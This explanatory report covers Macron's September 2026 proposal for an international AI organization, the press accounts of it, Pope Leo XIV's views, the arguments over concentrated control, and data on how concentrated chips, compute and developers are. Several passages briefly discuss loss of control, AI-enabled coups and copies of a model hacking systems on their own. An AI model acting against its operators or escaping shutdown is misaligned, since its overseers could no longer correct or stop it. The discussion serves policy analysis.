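# Macron's call for an international organization to control the most powerful AI

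## What Macron proposed on 25 September 2026

On 25 September 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron called for an international organization on artificial intelligence (AI) in a speech at the Élysée Palace welcoming Pope Leo XIV to France. His two reasons were that the most capable AI models might end up in a few hands and that humanity might lose control of the technology. In press accounts of the speech, he does not say which states would belong to the organization, what it could order anyone to do, or who would pay for it. A meeting he hosted on 9 November led to the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI safety and a much lighter instrument than an international organization.

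### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and calculates an output using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At first the weights are random and the output is noise. During training, a program runs the model over an enormous quantity of text, compares each prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds of training reward useful answers and completed tasks. The result is a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it a little further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

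A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many developers of such models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can choose their customers, set prices and withdraw the service. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, and cannot recall the copies. Macron calls such models "open source", though strictly that term also covers the program code and the training data.

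Training takes a great deal of processing power, or compute, which engineers measure in chips or arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One AI chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years to do this, and ten thousand such chips would need two and a half weeks. A university with a few dozen chips therefore could not train such a model in a practical time, and frontier developers use far more compute than this. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes many chips, so even a published model file is of limited use to someone without hardware.

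### The speech at the Élysée

Pope Leo XIV visited France from 25 to 28 September, the first official state visit by a pope in 18 years, according to Africanews' *Macron and Pope Leo XIV unite on AI risks and nuclear weapons* (2026). The Vatican's *Apostolic Journey of Pope Leo XIV to France* (2026) lists a courtesy visit to Macron at the Élysée at 11:00 on the 25th, followed there at 11:45 by a meeting with the authorities, civil society and the diplomatic corps. Nearly 500 people attended the meeting, where Macron spoke before the pope, according to Aleteia's *Pope takes up France's secularity in address to politicians* (2026). The guests included many cardinals, former president Nicolas Sarkozy and three former prime ministers, McElwee and Pineau report for Reuters in *Reçu à l'Elysée, Léon XIV place son voyage en France*.

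Macron gave the speech to welcome Pope Leo XIV, and only part of it was about AI. He spoke at length about peace, which he described as more than the silence of weapons, and about *laïcité*, the French separation of state and religion, which he insisted is not a denial of religion. Cuarto Poder's *La paz no es solo el silencio de las armas* reports that he also denounced a resurgence of attacks on people and property because of their religion. He then praised Leo's first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching devoted to AI, as an essential message. He said AI brings an unprecedented "anthropological rupture" and strikes at work, creative activity, research, education, information and social ties. ABC Color's *Macron defiende ante León XIV laicidad francesa y organización internacional* (2026), a dispatch from the Spanish agency EFE, reports these remarks and is the fullest press account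 of the speech.

The French wording of the central passage comes from an Agence France-Presse (AFP) dispatch, published in Canada as Noovo Info's *IA* (2026). Macron began with two slogans. The first was "L'intelligence artificielle doit être un serviteur et non un maître" (artificial intelligence must be a servant and not a master). The second played on two similar verbs, saying that the digital revolution must "entraîner et non enchaîner" (roughly, carry us along and not chain us up). ABC News' *Pope Leo meets with France's Macron in Paris* (2026) translates this fluently as "liberate, not enslave", but that makes Macron sound more like a campaigner against tyranny than he did in French.

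Macron then argued that "la responsabilité nous revient" (the responsibility falls to us) to prevent two outcomes. One is that the best-performing models end up "entre quelques mains qui auraient à décider pour toute l'humanité" (in a few hands that would have to decide for all of humanity). The other is that "ces avancées les plus exponentielles" (these most exponential advances) lead us to "perdre le contrôle" (lose control).

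The danger of a few hands is about concentration, meaning how far a few companies or states control the compute, the models or the decisions about access to them. As Macron worded it, his complaint is about who decides, so it would apply even if those few were generous, charged low prices and made no mistakes. He was vaguer about the loss of control. Among people who work on AI safety, the phrase has a fairly definite meaning, that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Macron's sentence could mean this or, more loosely, that the technology is developing faster than politics can respond.

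The two dangers, concentration and loss of control, both take power away from the public, but each can occur without the other. Two companies could hold every frontier model and keep them all perfectly obedient, which would be concentration without loss of control. Or a thousand laboratories could each have a frontier model, and one of them could build a system that nobody can switch off. The remedies can also conflict. Publishing the weights of the best models would reduce concentration, but nobody could then withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. Locking the best models away at one guarded site would make them easier to supervise, but would concentrate them completely. An organization meant to deal with both dangers needs a way to resolve this conflict, and Macron did not offer one in his reported remarks.

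The reports describe the proposal in one line. Macron wanted an international organization that reconciles technological progress, justice and humanism. AFP's French dispatch quotes only the words "organisation internationale". The longer phrase appears in translation, in Spanish in EFE's report and in Romanian in Libertatea's *Emmanuel Macron a cerut crearea unei organizații internaționale pentru reglementarea AI*, which draws on AFP. The two versions agree almost word for word, so the wording is probably close to what Macron said. But the line lists goods that the organization should serve, and "reconcile" is its only verb for what the organization would do. A natural guess is that justice corresponds to the worry about concentration in a few hands, and humanism to the worry about control.

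### What the press added

Many reports gave the organization more substance than the quoted sentences support. The most consequential addition is "companies or states." AFP's quotation has only "quelques mains" ("a few hands") and doesn't specify whose. *Макрон призова за международен контрол върху изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian report in Таралеж, for example, includes "companies or states" as a paraphrase outside the quotation marks. The addition matters because a warning about states is aimed at Washington and Beijing rather than mostly at a handful of firms, and a French president has diplomatic reasons not to specify which he means.

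Other reports described what the organization would do. The Italian agency Askanews, in Libero's *Macron*, described a body that would keep watch over AI. Africanews wrote of "international oversight" and added that the systems should not become instruments of oppression. According to Libertatea's headline, the organization would regulate AI. The Chilean broadcaster Cooperativa said its purpose was to prevent the uncontrolled growth of the technology. Cooperativa also reported that Macron had asked the pope to create it, which is surely a mistake, since the pope was the audience for the appeal. Watching, regulating and restraining growth are three different mandates. Macron may well favour one or more of them, but the sentences that AFP and EFE quote don't establish any of them.

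### An organization, as distinct from a summit or a declaration

The word Macron did use has a fairly settled legal meaning. In 2011 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of jurists that drafts rules for states, defined an international organization as one that is founded on a treaty or another instrument under international law and has its own legal personality. In practice, this means it can hire staff, own property, sign contracts and be held responsible for its own wrongs, separately from its member states. It has a budget and a decision-making procedure, and it keeps working between meetings.

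A summit has none of this. Leaders meet and talk, and whether another summit follows depends on the next host. Governments, and sometimes companies, sign a declaration to record what they intend to do. It may influence their behaviour through concern for their reputation, but usually no court or inspector holds them to it. The Paris Call is a declaration of this kind.

An international organization would be more durable than anything France could produce by inviting people to Paris. It would not necessarily be strong, because it would have only the powers its members gave it, and those vary widely among existing organizations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) mostly gathers data and issues recommendations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear plants. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, builds and runs machines that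 no member would pay for alone. Macron's wording could describe any of the three.

Much else about the organization depends on which powers it is given. A body that writes reports needs only a small secretariat. One that inspects companies needs technical staff and a legal right of entry, and one that trains a frontier model for its members to share would need data centres costing billions. Macron left membership undecided too. He did not say whether companies could join, or whether the organization should start without the United States, whose president, Donald Trump, opposes AI regulation, as Libertatea notes. An inspectorate would have little to inspect if the states where the leading developers work stayed out, but a group of willing states could, in principle, build a shared model without them.

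Macron could have had in mind a new treaty, a body created by the UN General Assembly or a new branch of an existing agency. These legal forms differ a good deal in speed and force. A treaty would be the slowest. Article 53 of the French constitution requires an act of parliament before France can ratify a treaty that relates to international organization or commits state finances, so Macron's signature alone would not be enough for France to join. He gave no timetable in the reported passages.

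### The week of the speech, and the time Macron has left

Macron made the proposal at the end of a week in which AI was already on the diplomatic agenda. He and Trump both addressed the UN General Assembly in New York on 22 September. The same day, Macron's office announced the roadmap of a coalition for protecting children in the age of AI (listed beside the Élysée's *Voyage apostolique du Pape Léon XIV en France*, 2026). On 23 September, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told the UN Security Council that the current progress of AI requires extreme attention.

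In Metz on 28 September, the last day of the pope's visit, Macron repeated that people must control technology and put it at the service of humanity. He tied this to the fight against disinformation and to his plan to limit minors' screen use, according to ABC Color's *Macron destaca ante el papa la raíz cristiana de Europa* (2026), also from EFE. The report adds nothing about an international organization.

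Macron's term ends in May 2027, and he cannot run for a third consecutive term. When he spoke at the Élysée, the election was about seven months away, which left very little time to negotiate a treaty and get parliaments to approve it. His successor will mostly decide whether France keeps pressing for the organization.

### Reactions in France

AFP also reported remarks on the subject that day by two politicians who hope to succeed Macron. One was Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the presidential candidate of the left-wing party La France insoumise and normally a fierce opponent of Macron, who wrote on X that Macron had "made the right choice". Mélenchon praised the call as one for a "world authority" on AI, such as the pope, China and more than 20 countries propose. This goes further than Macron's call for an organization, because an authority gives orders and an organization need not. Mélenchon was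 probably referring to the AI cooperation organization that Beijing has been promoting from Shanghai when he mentioned China, but he did not say so, and Macron did not endorse it in the remarks quoted.

Olivier Faure, who leads the Socialist Party and is seeking the presidency through a primary, was at a debate on AI in Marseille at the time. The international part of his proposal, which also had a national part, was for leaders and a group of experts to meet every year to review what AI offers and where its limits lie, as happens with the climate. The climate experts are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess published research without prescribing policy, and the leaders meet at the COPs, the yearly conferences of the states that have joined the UN climate treaty. A yearly AI meeting would be easier to get than a new organization with powers over anyone,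 because governments can attend without giving anything up. For the same reason, it would do little by itself about either of the dangers Macron described. Governments could learn from a yearly review that a few companies are pulling ahead, or that a model is becoming hard to control, but the review could not take a model away from anyone or stop it.

Faure called for a national public authority, comparable to the French medicines agency, that could test AI systems before they go on the market and identify those that pose a high risk. A company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it, but in his reported remarks Faure did not say whether the authority could refuse an AI system. Testing before sale would also miss models that developers keep for their own use and models that run only abroad. France would need the cooperation of other states to check those, which brings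 back the question of an international body.

ABC Color reported that the polls favoured Marine Le Pen, of the far right, to succeed Macron. AFP's dispatch carries no reaction from her.

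## Why control by a few is feared, and the case for it

Pope Leo XIV had already argued against control of AI by a few, at much greater length than Macron, in *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical that Macron praised in his speech. Leo published it on 25 May 2026, having signed it ten days earlier on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the conflict between capital and labour in the new factories. François Mabille, who directs a French observatory on the geopolitics of religion, told AFP that Leo XIV sees AI as a change comparable to the industrial revolution, according to Boursorama's *IA: le pape met en garde contre l'avènement d'un "paradis de machines"* (2026). Leo XIII defended private property but wanted the state to protect workers who could not bargain with their employers as equals, and Leo XIV takes much the same position on AI companies.

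### The argument of Magnifica Humanitas

In paragraph 4, Leo writes that technology has greatly improved living conditions over the centuries, but that each advance has also shown how tools can do harm when people do not put them at the service of the good. He objects that private companies set the terms of access to digital power while states lag behind, and that data, infrastructure and computing power collect in the hands of a few, who may then escape public control. He wants to "disarm" AI. Clubic's *Le pape Léon XIV est en France et veut désarmer l’intelligence artificielle* explains that he means more than autonomous weapons. He also wants to take AI out of the race for economic and cognitive power, and to stop systems from shutting people out of jobs or medical care on the basis of biased data.

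Leo draws on two older principles of Catholic social teaching. One is the universal destination of goods, the doctrine that God gave the earth and its goods to all people. Private property is legitimate as a way of putting those goods to use for everyone, so an owner may not simply shut others out from what they need. The Church long applied this mostly to land and food. In *Centesimus annus* (1991), John Paul II added that owning know-how and technology was becoming no less important than owning land. Applied to AI, the doctrine lets a company own the model it trained and charge for it, but the company has a duty to let others benefit. Low prices, taxes or a publicly owned model might all fulfill that duty, and the doctrine does not require anyone to publish a model's weights.

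The other principle is subsidiarity. In its classic statement, from 1931, Pius XI wrote that a larger body does wrong if it takes over what a smaller one can do for itself. The larger body should step in where the smaller one cannot manage, and should then support it without replacing it. This is an argument against letting a few distant companies decide what a school in Lyon or a hospital in Dakar may do with a model, and equally against letting a world organization decide. Under subsidiarity, an international body should take on only tasks that states cannot do alone, such as checking a model that its developer runs abroad.

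Leo urges governments, companies and the public to keep technology at the service of humanity, according to Angelus News' *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'*. Clubic lists his more specific requests: clear responsibility for what AI systems do, a way for people to contest automated decisions, and independent checks. He also thinks some deployments should go more slowly when protections have not kept up. A national parliament could legislate for all of this, but slowing deployment is the hardest for one country to do alone, because a developer refused permission in France could still release its model elsewhere, and French users might still reach it.

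Pope Leo asks for rules and checks on AI, which don't require a world authority. Mélenchon's claim that the pope proposes such an authority fits two earlier popes better, though they wanted one for peace and the economy. John XXIII called for a public authority with worldwide reach in *Pacem in terris* (1963), and Benedict XVI called for a "true world political authority" in *Caritas in veritate* (2009), after the financial crisis. Mabille told AFP that Leo wants to build an "ecosystem" of world governance for AI, but this is a researcher's interpretation, and "ecosystem" could mean almost anything from a network of experts to a treaty.

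The proposal closest to a world authority came from Paolo Benanti, a theologian who advises the Vatican on AI but was speaking for himself. On the day of Macron's speech, he suggested an "international AI tribunal" in remarks on the radio station France Culture, Boursorama reports. A tribunal would be much weaker than a world authority because it would judge disputes only when someone brought them, usually after the harm had occurred. Under present international law, it could judge only states that had accepted its jurisdiction.

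### What Leo said in September

Leo XIV discussed AI at the Élysée mainly as a matter of conscience. He took the phrase "paradise of machines" from Georges Bernanos, a French Catholic writer who attacked the industrial society of the 1940s for its obsession with efficiency and profit. Bernanos feared that blind obedience and irresponsibility would prevail in such a paradise. Leo said we urgently need to train minds in ethical discernment, the ability to see what is morally good, to avoid losing our humanity. He added that a free society protects the diversity of consciences and guards against authoritarian drift.

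Leo did not mention Macron's organization in this passage, and Boursorama reports no endorsement of it. Popes usually read such speeches from a text prepared in advance, so the omission should not be read as a refusal, but Macron could not cite the passage as support either. The Vatican's own best-known AI initiative, the Rome Call of 2020, is much more like a declaration than an organization. It is a list of ethical commitments that Microsoft and IBM signed with the Pontifical Academy for Life.

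Later that day Leo spoke at UNESCO, the UN's Paris-based agency for education, science and culture. He said that the vulnerability of children in the digital age must never become a pretext for exploiting them. UNESCO's director-general, Khaled el-Enany, had just called his agency the "ideal platform" for thinking about a framework for AI, which made it a possible competitor to the organization Macron had proposed.

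Leo went further on the flight back to Rome on 28 September, telling reporters that experts' concerns about AI deserve to be taken seriously and are not "fake news". The New Indian Express' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) describes these as concerns about AI going rogue, which is close to the strict meaning of loss of control. The week before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that fears about AI's dangers to humanity were a "hoax", according to Arab News' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom scenarios are not ‘fake news’*. Leo wanted more dialogue and study to keep AI from ever reaching a point where it could destroy humanity. Angelus News reports that he was "relatively optimistic" about this and slept at night, but warned against letting the race for power decide how the technology develops.

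Arab News and Angelus News quote one of Leo's remarks differently. Leo mentioned that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had announced a possible way to build guardrails into some models. In Arab News, he then says "He's the same one, however," who wants no limits and no government regulation. In Angelus News, he says "There is no one, however," who wants that. This changes a criticism of Huang into a claim that everybody accepts regulation. The Arab News version is more likely to be right, because the "however" makes little sense otherwise and Huang had told CBS News that month that he agreed with Trump that safety concerns were overblown.

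### What is wrong with a few good masters

Many people who don't share Leo's theology share his worry. Philip Pettit, a political philosopher, gives perhaps the clearest secular version in *Republicanism* (1997). A kind master may never interfere with his slave, but he could at any moment, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit calls this domination. A hospital that relies on one company's model is in a milder form of the same position. It may never lose access, but it has no say in whether it does. To escape that position, the hospital needs a court it can appeal to, another supplier, or a vote, however well the company behaves.

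Benanti worried that companies are investing so much in AI that democracies cannot intervene. He said the largest companies will invest 700 billion dollars next year, which he compared to the combined yearly output of Algeria and Portugal. His conclusion is rather hasty, since governments regulate other large industries, such as banking, and a state does not need to outspend a company to pass a law about it. But with spending this high, few states could build an alternative by themselves, so they will have trouble threatening to go elsewhere.

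The worst case is a seizure of power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone trying to take over a country has so far needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems could do that work and obeyed whoever ran them, a small group would no longer need those people's consent. This scenario requires obedient AI, so reducing Macron's second danger could increase the first.

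### The case for few hands

The first argument for control by a few is that fewer companies are easier to supervise. An inspector can learn how each of five companies trains its models, keep staff on site and notice when something changes, but cannot do the same for five thousand. Developers may also feel less pressure to hurry when there are fewer of them. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team can gain speed by skimping on safety. In the model, adding more teams can make a disaster more likely.

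Another argument for control by a few is the risk of misuse. Most people would use a powerful model harmlessly, but some would not, and the more capable the model, the more harm one person can do. Nearly all governments accept this reasoning for nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five nuclear-armed states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. This is plainly unequal, but hardly anyone thinks it would be better for every country to have a bomb.

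A world organization might also be the most dangerous body to put in control of the most powerful AI. A company's customers can go to a competitor, and citizens can vote out a government or emigrate, but nobody could move out of reach of an organization with a worldwide monopoly on the best AI. Kant, who wanted a league of peoples, warned in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a single world state would become a "soulless despotism". The organization would also be an obvious target for spies, and a member state that captured its leadership would gain control of the best AI, which it could otherwise get only by beating every rival laboratory.

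American politicians also point to competition with China. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, warned before a White House meeting with AI executives in late September that the United States could lose the AI race to China if it decided to "hyper-regulate", Arab News reports. If control by a few American companies would likely give way to control by a few Chinese ones, weakening the American companies would not help the rest of the world. This argument does not apply to an organization that binds both countries equally, but getting both to join would be hard.

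### The replies

Having few developers makes inspection cheaper, but supervision works only if the supervisor is stronger than the companies. A government whose economy, army and tax revenue depend on two AI developers will hesitate to shut one of them down, which makes enforcement harder. An international inspectorate might help with enforcement, since it would not depend on any one company for its revenue, but it would still need the backing of the developer's home state.

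The fear of a world despot is a reason to design the organization carefully, including its voting rules. If it had twenty members, for example, fifteen might have to agree before anyone could put its model to a new use, and any six might be able to suspend a use already under way. No single state could then turn the model on the others. But six states could also halt something useful, perhaps as a favour to a company at home. The details of the rules matter. At the International Monetary Fund, the most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, which holds a little over 16 per cent, can block them alone.

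States can also limit the mandate. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to answer the World Health Organization's question about whether using nuclear weapons was legal, because an international organization has only the functions its members gave it and the question fell outside the WHO's. Members can set an end date too. The European Coal and Steel Community, which France proposed in 1950, had a treaty with a fifty-year term that expired in 2002. Such limits would be enough for an organization that only inspects. I would trust them less for one that owned a frontier model, because its staff might be able to do things that nobody thought to forbid, and a court ruling would not by itself take the model away from them.

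The usual reply to concerns about misuse is that people can share access to a model without publishing its weights. The organization would keep the weights on guarded servers and let members send in questions and tasks. It could refuse dangerous requests, keep records and cut off members who broke the rules. This answers most of the objection, but it also creates a new gatekeeper, so members would want the voting rule to cover who may cut off a member and for what reasons.

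### Where Macron's two aims conflict

The two aims conflict because each additional holder of a model's weights adds to the risk of disaster. Suppose each holder has a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster, by losing the weights to thieves, misusing the model or failing to contain it. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* holders causes a disaster in a given year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 2 per cent for one holder, about 18 per cent for ten and about 87 per cent for a hundred. For ten holders together to be as safe as one, each would have to reduce its risk to about 0.2 per cent.

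Suppose instead that the disaster is a takeover. Each holder has a 2 per cent chance of attempting one, and the attempt fails unless a majority of holders take part. With one holder, the chance of a takeover is 2 per cent. With ten, at least six would have to try, and the chance of this is about one in 80 million. The real figure would be far higher, because states form alliances and don't make such choices independently. All these numbers are made up, but across a fairly wide range of assumptions, going from one holder to ten makes a takeover much less likely and an accident or theft much more likely.

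Loss of control in the strict sense poses the same kind of problem as theft. To stop a model that has begun to act against its operators' wishes, someone has to shut down every running copy. A company can switch off its own data centres, but nobody can switch off every copy of a model whose weights have been published.

A further problem arises when any holder can act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call it the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. If ten well-meaning laboratories each judge whether a model is safe to publish, and any one of them can make it available to everyone, the most optimistic laboratory decides for all. Publishing weights, which people often present as the opposite of control by a few, is itself a decision that a very small group makes for all of humanity.

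The conflict is less severe if more states get a vote on how a developer may use or release a model, since this would not spread the ability to do harm as sharing the weights would. An organization could therefore answer Macron's complaint, which was about who decides, while leaving the weights in one place. France may want more, because a state that can vote on a model but cannot run it still depends on whoever does.

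### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose an AI model can find serious flaws in widely used software. When someone reports a flaw, the software's maker writes a correction, called a patch, and users install it. Until they do, anyone else who knows of the flaw can break in. If the model takes one day to find a flaw, the maker takes ten days to write the patch, and most users take thirty more days to install it, most machines are safe from that flaw on day 41.

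If one company holds the model, it can keep the model private for sixty days, report the software flaws it finds, and release the model once most users have the patches. This works well if the company is honest and no rival catches up first. But the company also chooses whose software to check. It will probably begin with its large customers, and a hospital using an obscure records program may wait a long time. Its home government might also ask it to leave some flaws unreported so that spies can use them. Outsiders would struggle to notice this because they can't distinguish a flaw the company has hidden from one nobody has found.

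Ten governments would check a wider range of software, but all ten have intelligence agencies, which like to keep some flaws secret for their own use because reporting a flaw gets it fixed on rivals' computers too. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret, and in April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's program for exploiting it. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many users still had not installed it in May, when criminals used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, including in British hospitals. If ten governments kept collections of such flaws, thieves would have more places to steal them from.

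Sharing the same model would give each of the ten governments somewhat less reason to keep a flaw secret, because each would know that the other nine could find the same flaw and use it against them. A government could still quietly protect its own machines and leave everyone else's vulnerable.

If everyone has the model from the first day, small software makers can check their own code without asking permission, which they can't do under either of the other arrangements. Attackers can check that code too. In this example, they know about the flaw after one day and have forty days to use it, and much longer against old routers and hospital scanners that nobody updates. The danger is in the first few years, and things might well improve once developers routinely run the model on new code before selling it. If someone set a copy to break into systems by itself, no company or government could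 shut down all the other copies.

Macron's proposed organization could try to combine these. It could keep the model on guarded servers, let members and small software makers submit code, require anyone who finds a flaw to report it to the software's maker, and have members vote on a date for wider access. For software, this might serve both of his aims reasonably well, because patches eventually make most of the model's discoveries harmless. It would work less well for a model that could help someone design a dangerous virus. Vaccines take far longer than patches to develop and distribute, and some viruses still have no vaccine, so members might never find a safe date.

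## How concentrated the most powerful AI is

Whether the most powerful AI is in "a few hands" depends on the part of the industry. One Taiwanese company makes almost all the leading chips, and five American companies own most of the computing capacity. But several developers compete to have the best model, and Chinese developers publish the weights of models that are only months behind the best.

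Chipmakers and AI developers seldom publish exact numbers, so most of the figures here are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that works from company accounts, analysts' reports and customs records. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It converts other chips by dividing their peak number of 8-bit operations (fast, low-precision arithmetic) per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* explains. Because the conversion uses peak speed, it overstates the useful work done by chips with slow memory. The sales estimates are also rough, with the top of the range usually about twice the bottom.

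### Chips

Chip manufacture is the most concentrated layer. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design chips but have no factories that could make them if TSMC stopped.

Chip design is somewhat less concentrated. The usual way to put a number on this is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

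H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When shares are measured in per cent, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal-sized firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one giant and four small rivals scores much higher than one with five equal firms. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800 and moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

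Voronoi's *Ranked* gives the compute that five chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, from which one can work out the index.

| Designer | Compute shipped (thousand H100-equivalents) | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960 | 65.6 | 4,298 |
| Google | 976 | 21.6 | 467 |
| AMD | 226 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Amazon | 221 | 4.9 | 24 |
| Huawei | 132 | 2.9 | 9 |
| Total | 4,515 | 100 | 4,823 |

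A score of about 4,800 is far above the line for high concentration and close to what two equal firms would produce. Nvidia's share accounts for nearly nine tenths of the score, so errors in the smaller shares would barely change it. If Nvidia's true share were 60 per cent, the score would still be about 4,300.

The result depends on what counts as the market. Google was the only direct buyer of its own chips until 2026, and Amazon puts its chips in its own data centres and rents them out. A government that wanted to buy chips outright in 2025 could therefore choose among Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Among those three, Nvidia's share was 89 per cent and the index was about 8,000.

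Google's chips are the main challenge to Nvidia. Shipments of them doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Google's share of the market may not have risen, though, because other companies' shipments are growing too. Epoch estimates that the compute sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If the total in the table grew at that rate, it would have reached about 9 million H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2026, and Google's share would still be 22 per cent.

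### Data centres

Epoch AI estimates from chip purchases up to the end of 2025 that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). To get these figures, Epoch divides each chipmaker's estimated sales among its known customers. Where the division is uncertain, it runs the calculation many times with different plausible values and reports the median.

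Ownership of compute is less concentrated than chip design. Google's quarter of the world's compute adds 625 to the index, and the other four companies add at least 529 in total, the amount if all four were the same size. The rest belongs to many smaller owners and adds little. The index for owners is at least 1,150 and probably below 1,800, which would make ownership moderately concentrated.

The same chips are very concentrated by country. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to customs and production data summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These shares give an index of about 5,300, slightly higher than for chip design.

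Estimates of China's share of compute vary considerably. China owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, and its share was falling, but this figure omits smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by then. Adding its middle estimate of 660,000 would raise China's share to about 8 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the share at around 11 per cent, but it measures electrical power rather than calculations, which raises the share of a country whose chips need more electricity for the same work. By any of these estimates, the United States has several times as much compute as China.

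China is also unlikely to close the gap soon with its own chips. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

Europe has even less. France, Germany and Japan have traditionally been strong in scientific supercomputing, but they had only marginal shares of the large AI clusters that Epoch AI had counted by May 2025. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share will be around 5 per cent in 2031, even after a great deal of building. France has plenty of nuclear electricity, but at present it would have to buy chips made in Taiwan from an American company.

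### The developers

OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops Claude, rent nearly all of the chips they use rather than owning them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers each had available in December 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million.

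The estimate for OpenAI is fairly reliable because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Google does not publish how much of its capacity goes to DeepMind, so DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million, and it may well have been ahead of OpenAI.

Among these five, the index is about 2,200, which is what four or five firms of equal size would produce. Together they used only about a third of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also concludes that most of the capacity probably goes to something other than frontier AI. Google and Meta, for example, use a lot of it to choose which advertisements and videos people see. Much of the compute outside the leading laboratories still belongs to the same large companies, which could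 move it to frontier models or rent it to the developers if that paid better.

### What the index misses

The index treats every firm as an independent rival. If two firms each have half a market, the index is 5,000. If the same investors own both, those investors gain nothing when one firm takes customers from the other, and the two may behave more like a monopoly, which would score 10,000. AI companies have many ownership ties. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, although Google's own models compete with Anthropic's. The big index funds own shares in nearly all the listed companies involved. A modified index adds a term for common owners, but computing it requires knowing how much influence each investor has, and a minority stake in a private company may bring a lot of influence or hardly any.

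Renting compute creates another tie. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX now rents out capacity to Anthropic and Google too. The index for developers counts Anthropic as a full competitor of Google, but Google could seriously hamper Anthropic by declining to renew a contract. This is unlikely in an ordinary year because of existing contracts and the rent Google would lose. It would be more likely if compute became so scarce that Google wanted all of its capacity for its own models.

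For Macron's purposes, the most important omission is government power over developers. All five developers in Epoch's estimates are American, so one government can give orders to all of them. Counting that government as the holder raises the index for the five from 2,200 to 10,000. The Chinese government has at least as much power over Chinese developers. A market can therefore have enough firms to satisfy a competition authority while a foreign customer still depends on one government's decision.

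### How far behind the others are

Epoch AI compares models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights, by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or 8 points on the index. Since the best open-weight models are now Chinese, this is also a recent measure of China's lag, at the short end of the earlier range.

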